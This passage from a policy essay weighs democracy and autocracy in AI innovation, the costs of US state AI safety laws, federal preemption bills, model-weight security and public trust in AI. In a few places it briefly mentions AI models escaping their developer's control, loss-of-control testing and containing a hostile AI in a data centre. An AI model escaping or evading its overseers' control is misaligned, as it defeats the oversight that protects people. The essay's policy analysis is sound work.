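To test whether any government contract would have had the same effect, the researchers compared the police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency in an area with similar unrest. The police suppliers still produced about ten more products. When the researchers controlled for company and contract size, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. They argue that controlling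 for contract size removes part of the real effect, since large contracts are one way police demand helps companies.

Police suppliers were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a big difference in an industry where few companies export. In an American government test of facial recognition, Chinese companies held the top four places. The researchers found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial recognition companies, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

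Repression seems to matter for innovation mainly because it makes the police buy more. Police contracts helped commercial software even in quieter places, and contracts that followed unrest helped at least as much. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation, and they describe most of the new products as small inventions.

### The value of state data

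An algorithm trained to follow a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper around a store, so a company may be able to use what it learns from police video in products for private customers. Because a police contract also brings a company money, connections and prestige, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tried to isolate the effect of the data.

They compared two groups of companies that had won a first contract with the police. One group worked for police in prefectures with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the other for police in prefectures with fewer. Since both groups had police contracts, the difference between them should mostly reflect the amount of video. This triple-differences design compares output before and after a contract, between companies that have and have not yet won one, and between contracts with more and less data.

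Three years after their contracts, companies with less data had produced 5.8 more commercial products than before, adjusting for general trends, and companies with more data had produced 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20% of what the companies had made before the contracts. The companies with more data also produced 2.9 more products for government, so serving the state did not come at the expense of private customers.

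Companies that won the contracts with more data were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. But before the contracts, they had followed similar trends to the companies whose contracts came with less data, and the result held when the researchers controlled for each company's age, capital and earlier output. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts from a company's home province, where it might have political connections.

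The figures suggest that data was useful but not the main benefit. Data accounts for about a quarter of the increase among companies that had more of it, and companies with less data had the rest of the increase too. The effect also varied over time, from about one product after a year to half a product after 18 months and almost two after three years. Both studies used software to decide whether products were for government or commercial customers, and the software was right only about 72% of the time.

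### From faces to general-purpose models

Facial recognition benefits unusually from state involvement because the police are a major customer and own video that private companies can't easily replace. General-purpose models learn mostly from text and code, much of which is on the internet. Footage from street cameras does not help a model write software or prove a theorem, and Chinese labs have a more serious shortage of chips than of data.

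Most of the companies building China's language models are also different from those that supplied the police. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, private investors funded Moonshot, and neither began as a police supplier. But there is some overlap. Alibaba and Baidu also work on facial recognition, and MiniMax's founder was an executive at SenseTime, one of China's best-known facial recognition companies. The surveillance boom may therefore have helped Chinese language models by training engineers and managers, an effect neither study measured.

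State data could matter more in other fields. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman mention health records and satellite data, which governments hold in large amounts. Police might also become big customers for language models that read messages, as Amodei fears. That would bring developers money, and perhaps data on how people write in private. But unlike a camera, a chatbot that answers questions from the public can spread ideas the party dislikes, so China's leaders have more reason to restrict language models than facial recognition. This is the kind of selective blocking one would expect from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

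State support can also misdirect research. In *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of their work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that demand from surveillance states may promote growth but also distort innovation and take resources from other uses. For example, if a country's best engineers are trained to build facial recognition systems, fewer may be available to work on other problems.

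Democracies can also create state demand for innovation. *AI-tocracy* compares China's police contracts to the work of DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the beginnings of the internet. A democracy can buy AI for its armed forces or share health records with companies under privacy rules. Both studies of China compare companies within the country, so they can't show whether China's system produces more innovation than America's would with similar public spending.

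### What this says about the United States and China

The United States was a democracy and China an autocracy throughout the decades these cross-country studies cover. The studies' estimates of democracy's effects come from countries that changed their type of government, such as Argentina, which became democratic in 1973, had a military coup in 1976 and returned to democracy in 1983. China is only one of the comparison countries.

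Comparing the United States with China cannot show whether democracies innovate better, because the two countries also differ in wealth, population, allies, universities and access to chips. Any of these could explain America's current lead in AI, or a Chinese lead if China overtook it. Germany, India and Japan, which are democracies, have no frontier model, and neither does Russia, which is an autocracy.

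The studies count against the strongest claims on both sides. The research on facial recognition shows that an autocracy can produce competitive AI, at least when the technology helps it stay in power. The growth studies make it hard to argue that democracy is generally an economic burden. And if democracy has no effect on innovation, as Gao and colleagues' results may suggest, a country should not expect to get more inventions by weakening its courts or its press.

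The measure of democracy that Acemoglu and colleagues used covers only elections, checks on leaders and, to a lesser extent, civil rights, so their growth results are not evidence about safety rules for AI developers.

Any boost democracy gives to growth also seems to come slowly. Even the higher estimate is less than one percentage point a year, and part of that comes from better schools and health care. America's lead in AI is measured in months, and a change in chip exports could affect it much sooner than a change in the political system could.

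## How much do safety laws slow AI development?

The safety laws that American states have passed so far probably slow frontier AI by days rather than months. Most of their requirements apply to the largest developers, which mainly have to publish documents and report accidents. A law that made companies wait for permission before each release could cause much longer delays, and some federal proposals would let the government block a model.

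### The case against safety laws

America's lead in models is only about four to six months, so a rule that delayed every American model by a month would use up roughly a fifth of it. President Trump makes a simpler version of this argument. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." He said there could be guardrails but did not name any. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also accepted "some guardrails", as long as America did not lose its edge.

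The administration had already applied this reasoning to the states. Its 2025 AI Action Plan described AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage, and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's chief AI adviser, led the campaign against state laws. In October 2025 he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He later argued that AI is a matter for the federal government because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in all fifty. The White House has since asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

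Fifty sets of rules would burden small firms most, because much of the cost of compliance, such as working out what a law requires, doesn't depend on a company's size. If keeping up with every state's rules cost $1 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, and a company with $100 billion would spend 0.001%. Large companies might even welcome such rules because they keep rivals out, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting them for that reason. A single strict state could also set the rules for the whole country, because a developer can't easily build a different model for each state.

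Opponents of modest safety laws often fear that stricter ones will follow, and recent history gives that fear some support. In 2025 Anthropic backed state laws that required little more than disclosure. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that independent experts test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI. The government could then block a model that failed. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make the right trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective at the same time.

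When Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to develop superintelligence, according to Superville and Tang. Such a pact would require no new law, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers to those that continued.

### What the laws require

The three main state safety laws put their heaviest duties on companies far larger than the start-ups Sacks worries about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who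 report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

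None of these laws makes a company wait for government approval before it releases a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice had become law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. If a company already tests its models and publishes the results, a law that requires this adds mostly paperwork.

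The three laws are similar, which also weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. A company that prepares to report incidents within 72 hours will have little trouble meeting a 15-day limit, so complying with the second law takes less work than complying with the first. This could change if more states pass laws that define incidents or audits differently.

Sacks's argument about small firms applies better to other state laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size, including start-ups, to publish summaries of their training data, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) points out.

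The European Union's AI Act goes much further than any of the state laws. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they train them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These stricter duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines for model developers can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The Act also covers organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or lending.

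The rules for sensitive uses in the EU's AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Act applies to anyone who sells AI in Europe, including Chinese companies, so it does not by itself favour China. A company can also keep a product out of Europe and continue to develop it. Meta did this in 2024 with its Llama models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation.

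### The fight over preemption

Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can replace them with a national law.

The main attempt of 2026 to override state AI laws began in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on developing AI but not laws on its use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override all three state safety laws. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so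 far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Anthropic took a similar position that month, urging Congress to leave state laws in place until it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher draft that senators were working on. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, let the government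 block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

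Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that it would override the three state laws while letting evaluators certify themselves. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, which would give evaluators a reason to compete by offering the easiest audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would also have to weigh the harm to its developer, but would have no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on preemption, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

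Anthropic's leaked draft would slow AI development much less than rules like those for aircraft, which Amodei has used as a comparison. A regulator must approve a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers, whereas the draft would let a company release its model unless the government won a court case. Such a law would delay developers only slightly, which is also why safety advocates think it would stop so little.

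Democrats won Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for independent tests of advanced models and clearer liability when AI causes harm. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers. But Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, and an accident could change Republicans' minds. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI down, but also because they doubted spending on data centres would pay off. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

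### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 what laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost. He favours such laws but set out his figures clearly enough for others to check.

Alexander started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that METR spent about $5 million a year and Apollo about $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He added another 1% for laws that might come next, such as requirements for independent audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage over China in compute shrinks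 to about 9.8-fold (10 / 1.02).

The formula that converts a compute advantage into a lead also converts an added cost into a delay. If laws raise a company's training costs by a share *c*, and compute grows *g*-fold a year, the company loses ln(1 + *c*) / ln *g* years. With fourfold growth, the losses are as follows:

| Added to the cost of training | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days |
| 2% | 5 days |
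| 10% | 25 days |
| 25% | 59 days |
| 100% | 6 months |

At 2%, the loss is tiny compared with the effect of large chip sales to China, which could shorten America's compute lead by more than a year. Alexander also considers what would happen if his estimate were too low by a factor of ten and ten such laws were passed. Together they would double the cost of training and cause a six-month delay, which is as long as the whole American lead in models. The estimate supports the present laws, but it doesn't show that a country can keep adding new ones without reducing its lead.

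The estimate depends heavily on the cost of training GPT-6, which Alexander could only guess, and outsiders often guess too high, as Kaplan noted about Claude. Alexander's 1% of $25 billion is $250 million. Lawyers and testers don't get cheaper when training does, so if a model cost only $1 billion to train, that $250 million would be 25% of the training cost. His narrower figure of $25 million for the tests would be 2.5%, or about a week of delay.

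The true burden is probably closer to the lower figure. A large developer can spread the cost of a safety team over several models, and it spends a great deal on research besides the final training run. Its progress may also depend more on chips than on money. When chips are scarce, a company that saved $25 million on testing might not be able to buy more of them.

### When delay matters more than money

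A bigger problem is that Alexander expresses everything, including delay, as a share of training costs. Suppose a law requires a test that costs $25 million and takes 30 days. Counted only as an added expense on a $25 billion training run, the test sets the developer back about six hours. But if the developer can't release the model until the test is over, customers wait 30 days, which is over a hundred times as long.

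Such a wait slows development if the company has to stop work until the test is over. A company that normally takes three months per model would then take four, and finish three models in a year instead of four. If the company can use the model internally and start training the next one during the test, each release comes a month late, but the delays don't add up.

Requiring approval before release could slow AI development much more than requiring disclosure, because a company can write a safety report while it finishes a model but can't sell a model that is waiting for permission. Amodei says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he wants faster approvals because he expects AI to produce more drugs than regulators can handle. He also lists drug regulation among the examples for AI regulation to follow. Testing an AI model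 should be much quicker because it doesn't require years of clinical trials, but an AI regulator could still end up with the kind of backlog he expects for drugs.

Approval delays would matter more if AI came to do much of the research on its successors. For example, if each generation of AI helped to build the next, four generations might take a company 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in all. If the company had to wait a month for approval before using each new model in its own research, the total would rise to 26.5 months. The wait would add 8% to the time for the first generation and 67% to the time for the last. A rival that started six months later but faced no such rule would finish only two months behind.

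If the company lost one month at the start and none afterwards, it would reach every later stage just one month late. The delay compounds only when a rule stops work in every cycle, and no American state has such a rule. SB 53 requires large developers to consider the risks of models they use internally, but it doesn't make them wait. Amodei's proposal to test for automated research could become such a rule if Congress applied it to internal use as well as to release.

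Some of the delay would also affect China, because if American companies released their models a month later, Chinese labs would have to wait longer to distill them. A rule on internal use is again the exception, since it could slow a company's research without changing which models its rivals can already buy.

### Rules for developers and rules for users

Alexander thinks Americans who worry about China are focusing on the wrong laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the companies that build models, where America is ahead. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulates the organisations that use them. As passed, it covered schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. It required them to assess every year whether the system might discriminate, tell people that they were using it, and let them appeal decisions. The legislature postponed the law before it took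 effect.

A rule for users covers many more organisations, most of which have no AI experts. A small company might decide that software for sorting job applications is not worth the legal risk, and the start-up selling it would lose a customer. China's "fast follow" strategy focuses on this kind of adoption. If diffusion decides who benefits from AI, as Ding argues it did for earlier technologies, a law like Colorado's could hurt America more than a law that costs OpenAI 1% of what it spends on a training run.

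Alexander doesn't estimate how much the law would slow AI development, and admits that this would be hard to measure. He also has little sympathy for the law's purpose, since he considers "algorithmic discrimination" a poorly defined idea. Someone rejected for a job by a computer may think the right to an appeal is worth some delay. Still, his distinction exposes a weakness in the plans for preemption. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on developing AI but kept laws on using it. If Alexander is right, the draft would have removed many of the rules that slow development only a little and kept the ones that slow it a lot. It would have helped small developers in one respect, by ending California's requirement that they publish summaries of their training data.

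The Trump administration has noticed the problem with rules for users, and the president's order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law by name. In Europe, too, the Commission proposed to delay mainly the rules for sensitive uses, not those for general-purpose models.

### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Economists have measured how some other laws affect innovation. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French companies, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, such as having to set up a works council and share profits with staff. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to invent anything that would make it grow.

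Using official records on French companies and their patents, the three economists found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. They also found that companies usually patented more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. From a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%, mostly because companies did less research. The rules reduced small improvements but did not seem to reduce radical inventions.

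The American safety laws also have a threshold, $500 million in revenue, but few AI companies are near it. Those that are usually hope to grow many times larger, so the cost of an audit is unlikely to deter them from growing. By contrast, a French company with 49 employees might gain little by hiring one more. The French study is a better guide to what could happen if lawmakers set the threshold low enough that hundreds of start-ups were near it.

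The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen without a high threshold. It limits how organisations of any size can use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The paper estimated that the law would reduce app use by about a third in the long run, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular.

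The effects are large, but some of the fall could have had other causes. Google sold apps worldwide and many developers outside Europe also had to comply, so the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. An app maker with two employees also has little in common with OpenAI, so the result is more relevant to Colorado's law, or to California's rule on training data, than to SB 53.

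Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the same law's effect on investors, using technology start-ups in the United States as a comparison group for those in the EU. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, as first circulated in 2018, estimated that after May 2018 the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The data covered only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce the law.

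Part of that gap may reflect money that moved from Europe to America, which would be a loss for Europe but not for innovation as a whole. American AI companies are less likely to lose investors to China, because the US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI. Investors could respond to a state law by moving money to another state, which would not change the national lead. They couldn't avoid a federal law that way, so they might put less into AI altogether.

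SB 53 has been in force since the beginning of 2026, so its effect on AI progress can be roughly checked. Epoch AI's figures imply that the best models have recently improved faster than their average rate since September 2024. AI now speeds up AI research, so progress might have been faster still without the law, but any delay was too small to stand out in these figures.

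## Can safeguards make a country's AI stronger?

Some safeguards probably make a country's AI stronger. The best case is for security rules that stop rivals from stealing models, because one theft could shorten America's lead by months, while the present safety laws probably shorten it by days. Preventing accidents could also save time. The more popular argument, that safety rules build trust and trust gets people to use AI, has weaker support. Americans became warier of AI in 2026, yet more of them use it than before.

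### Protecting models from theft

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters takes up 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave a company's network. If the limit were one megabyte a second, the file would take almost nine days to get out, and security staff might notice in that time.

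SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or their own staff. Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that this was the strictest AI cybersecurity rule in force, and that only people worried about AI safety had pushed for one. The measures that contain a hostile AI within a data centre also help protect the centre from Chinese spies.

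By a rough calculation, preventing the theft of model weights could matter more than the delay safety laws cause. Chinese developers took about seven months to match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, counting from the day Anthropic's staff first had it. If thieves had stolen the weights for them that day, they would have had the same capability seven months sooner. If safety laws slow American developers by five days, the laws would need to cut the chance of such a theft by about 2.4 percentage points (5 days divided by 210) to make up for the delay.

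Nobody knows whether SB 53 cuts the risk by that much, since a company can describe weak security and still comply. Companies also have their own reasons to guard their models. But a company whose weights are stolen suffers only part of the damage, and the country suffers the rest, so companies may spend less on security than the country would like.

AI companies also have secrets other than weights that are worth stealing. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. A rule about weights would not have covered those files, and it does not stop distillation, which needs only a customer's account.

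Alexander's other example is chips that report their location. Safety advocates want them so that governments could one day check whether everyone was complying with an agreed pause, but they would also make smuggling harder. The Institute for Progress forecasts that smuggling would shorten America's compute lead by about ten months if compute grows fourfold a year, so even a partly effective tracking system could gain America more time than it loses to current safety laws.

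### Preventing a backlash

Governments often overreact to disasters. Alexander's example is aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he thinks a fairly small AI accident could have a similar effect. Suppose an accident led Congress to halt frontier training for a year. A law that delayed training by five days would then be worth having if it made the accident about 1.4 percentage points less likely.

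The usual comparison is with nuclear power, where an accident worsened a decline that had already begun. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Then, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but regulators stopped issuing licences for a time and then added requirements that made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build. They did not authorise another new reactor until 2012.

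Opponents of AI regulation can cite the same history, since new safety rules caused some of the damage. Both sides can be right if the rules written after an accident are worse than rules that might have prevented it.

An accident in one country can also cause a backlash in others. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors. China stopped approving new reactors but resumed approvals in late 2012. American safety rules would therefore not protect American companies from a backlash after an accident with a Chinese model, and Beijing might recover from its own backlash sooner than a democracy would.

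Aviation is the more encouraging comparison. In the 1920s American aircraft companies asked for federal regulation because they thought passengers would not fly without it. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929. The law can't account for all of the growth, because Charles Lindbergh made flying glamorous in 1927 and the government was paying airlines to carry mail.

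The Boeing 737 MAX is a better-documented case, in which light supervision saved the company some time at first but did it far more harm later. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane before the United States did, American airlines could not fly it for 20 months, and Boeing lost about $20 billion. Its European rival Airbus became the world's largest maker of passenger jets.

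Pilots also learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976 they have been able to report mistakes to NASA, usually without being punished. AI companies have less reason to report theirs. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the company that reports it bears the burden and may show attackers where it is weak. A law that requires every large developer to report incidents reduces the disadvantage of reporting first.

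### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He reasoned that managers overlook profitable improvements until a rule forces them to look. Dutch flower growers, for example, were polluting soil and water with pesticides. Under pressure to stop, they moved their flowers into greenhouses with recirculating water, where they used less fertiliser and grew better flowers.

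Economists now separate three versions of this idea:

- The weak version is that regulation leads companies to innovate in some way.
- The strong version is that these innovations save or earn more than the regulation costs.
- The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

The standard objection to the strong version is that companies want profits, so they would already have made any improvement that paid for itself.

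Tests have generally supported the weak version. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The strong version has less support. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single firms or industries, perhaps because some of the gains go to other companies. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) describes an earlier study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both versions together. That study found that regulation made companies spend more on research,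 but its net effect on their performance was negative.

If AI is similar, safety laws should lead to better safety methods and have little effect on the competitiveness of the companies that pay for those methods. SB 53 at least has the flexible form that Porter recommended, since each developer writes its own safety framework.

Safety research has sometimes made AI much more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, trained AI by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT. No law had required this work, so it is evidence for doing safety research but not for Porter's claim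 about regulation.

### Does trust make people use more AI?

Most Americans want more caution with AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even among Republicans, 54% said it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

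Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China.

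These polls show that safety rules would be popular, but not that they would lead people to use AI more. Recent trends suggest that distrust does not keep many people from using it. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found negative views, but more people were using chatbots. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI every day at work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%.

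AI use might have grown even faster with more trust. Trust probably matters more for some uses than others. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe without trusting it, but would want more assurance before letting it pay bills or read an X-ray. The surveys count anyone who does any of these things as a user, so they can't show whether distrust is holding back the more valuable uses.

Foreign trust in a government's AI regulation has not determined which models people use either. Stanford HAI cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The EU has the strictest rules of the three but no frontier model, while Chinese open-weight models have spread widely even though China was the least trusted.

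### Adoption in the two countries

National surveys suggest that the two countries use AI about equally. An official report described in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) found that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports surveys from November 2025 in which 50% of adults used it outside work and 41% of workers used it in their jobs.

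Microsoft uses one method for both countries and gets a different result. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States and 15.4% in China use AI. The American figure had reached 31.3% by early 2026, only 21st in the world, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). But Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. The Chinese estimate probably misses many people who use Chinese apps on their phones.

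Estimates for American businesses vary just as much. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That estimate is based on payments by customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and many of those customers are technology firms. The Census Bureau surveys a more representative group, and its figure for early October was 24.6% (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

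### Do safety rules persuade firms and hospitals?

There is little direct evidence that safety rules or independent tests make organisations adopt more AI. A good test would compare similar hospitals or firms before and after a rule took effect for only some of them, but the adoption surveys don't do this.

Health care is one of the most heavily regulated industries in America, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, slightly above the average for all businesses, according to Kent Applied. Heavy regulation has not kept AI out, but it may not have helped either, since a clinic can use AI for notes and billing without relying on it for a diagnosis.

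Researchers have run better tests on an older technology, electronic medical records. In 2009 the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared American states whose laws had changed at different times and found that laws restricting the sharing of patient data reduced hospitals' adoption of these records by about a quarter. Although privacy laws might reassure patients, these laws slowed adoption because records are less useful to a hospital that can't exchange them with others.

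A 2016 study led by Idris Adjerid looked at networks through which hospitals share patient records. Privacy laws alone tended to reduce the number of networks. But among states that paid hospitals to join them, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase. This is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can speed up adoption, though it did so only when combined with funding. The study also concerns privacy, so its findings may not apply to testing AI for dangerous abilities.

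### Why are people in China more enthusiastic?

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. This suggests that democratic safeguards are not necessary for public confidence in AI.

Part of the gap may come from the survey. Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and well off than most of the country. Some may also hide their doubts. Political scientists can test for this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. When Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues did this in China, they measured support for the Communist Party at between 50% and 70%, compared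 with over 90% when people were asked directly. The effect on questions about AI should be smaller, because criticising a chatbot is less dangerous than criticising the party. Even a drop that large would leave Chinese respondents more positive than Americans.

State messaging may also explain some of the Chinese enthusiasm, since Beijing promotes AI and can suppress bad news about it. But Indonesians, who vote in competitive elections, were almost as enthusiastic in the same survey, at 80%. Fast economic growth may explain more of the pattern in Asia, where many people have seen their incomes rise as new technology arrived. Growth does not explain why Latin Americans, whose economies have mostly grown slowly, are also more excited about AI than Europeans.

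People may also get different things out of AI. In the 32-country survey for 2026, 49% of American workers said it had saved them time, compared with an average of 62%, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Ipsos links their pessimism to wider distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful."

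Public enthusiasm for AI evidently doesn't require democratic safeguards, which weakens the claim that democracies will win because people trust their AI. But dropping safeguards may not make Americans as enthusiastic as the Chinese, because Americans already distrust AI companies and want more rules for them. If Ipsos is right about the cause, safety tests alone won't change many minds, since they don't affect who gets the money.

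### Opposition to data centres

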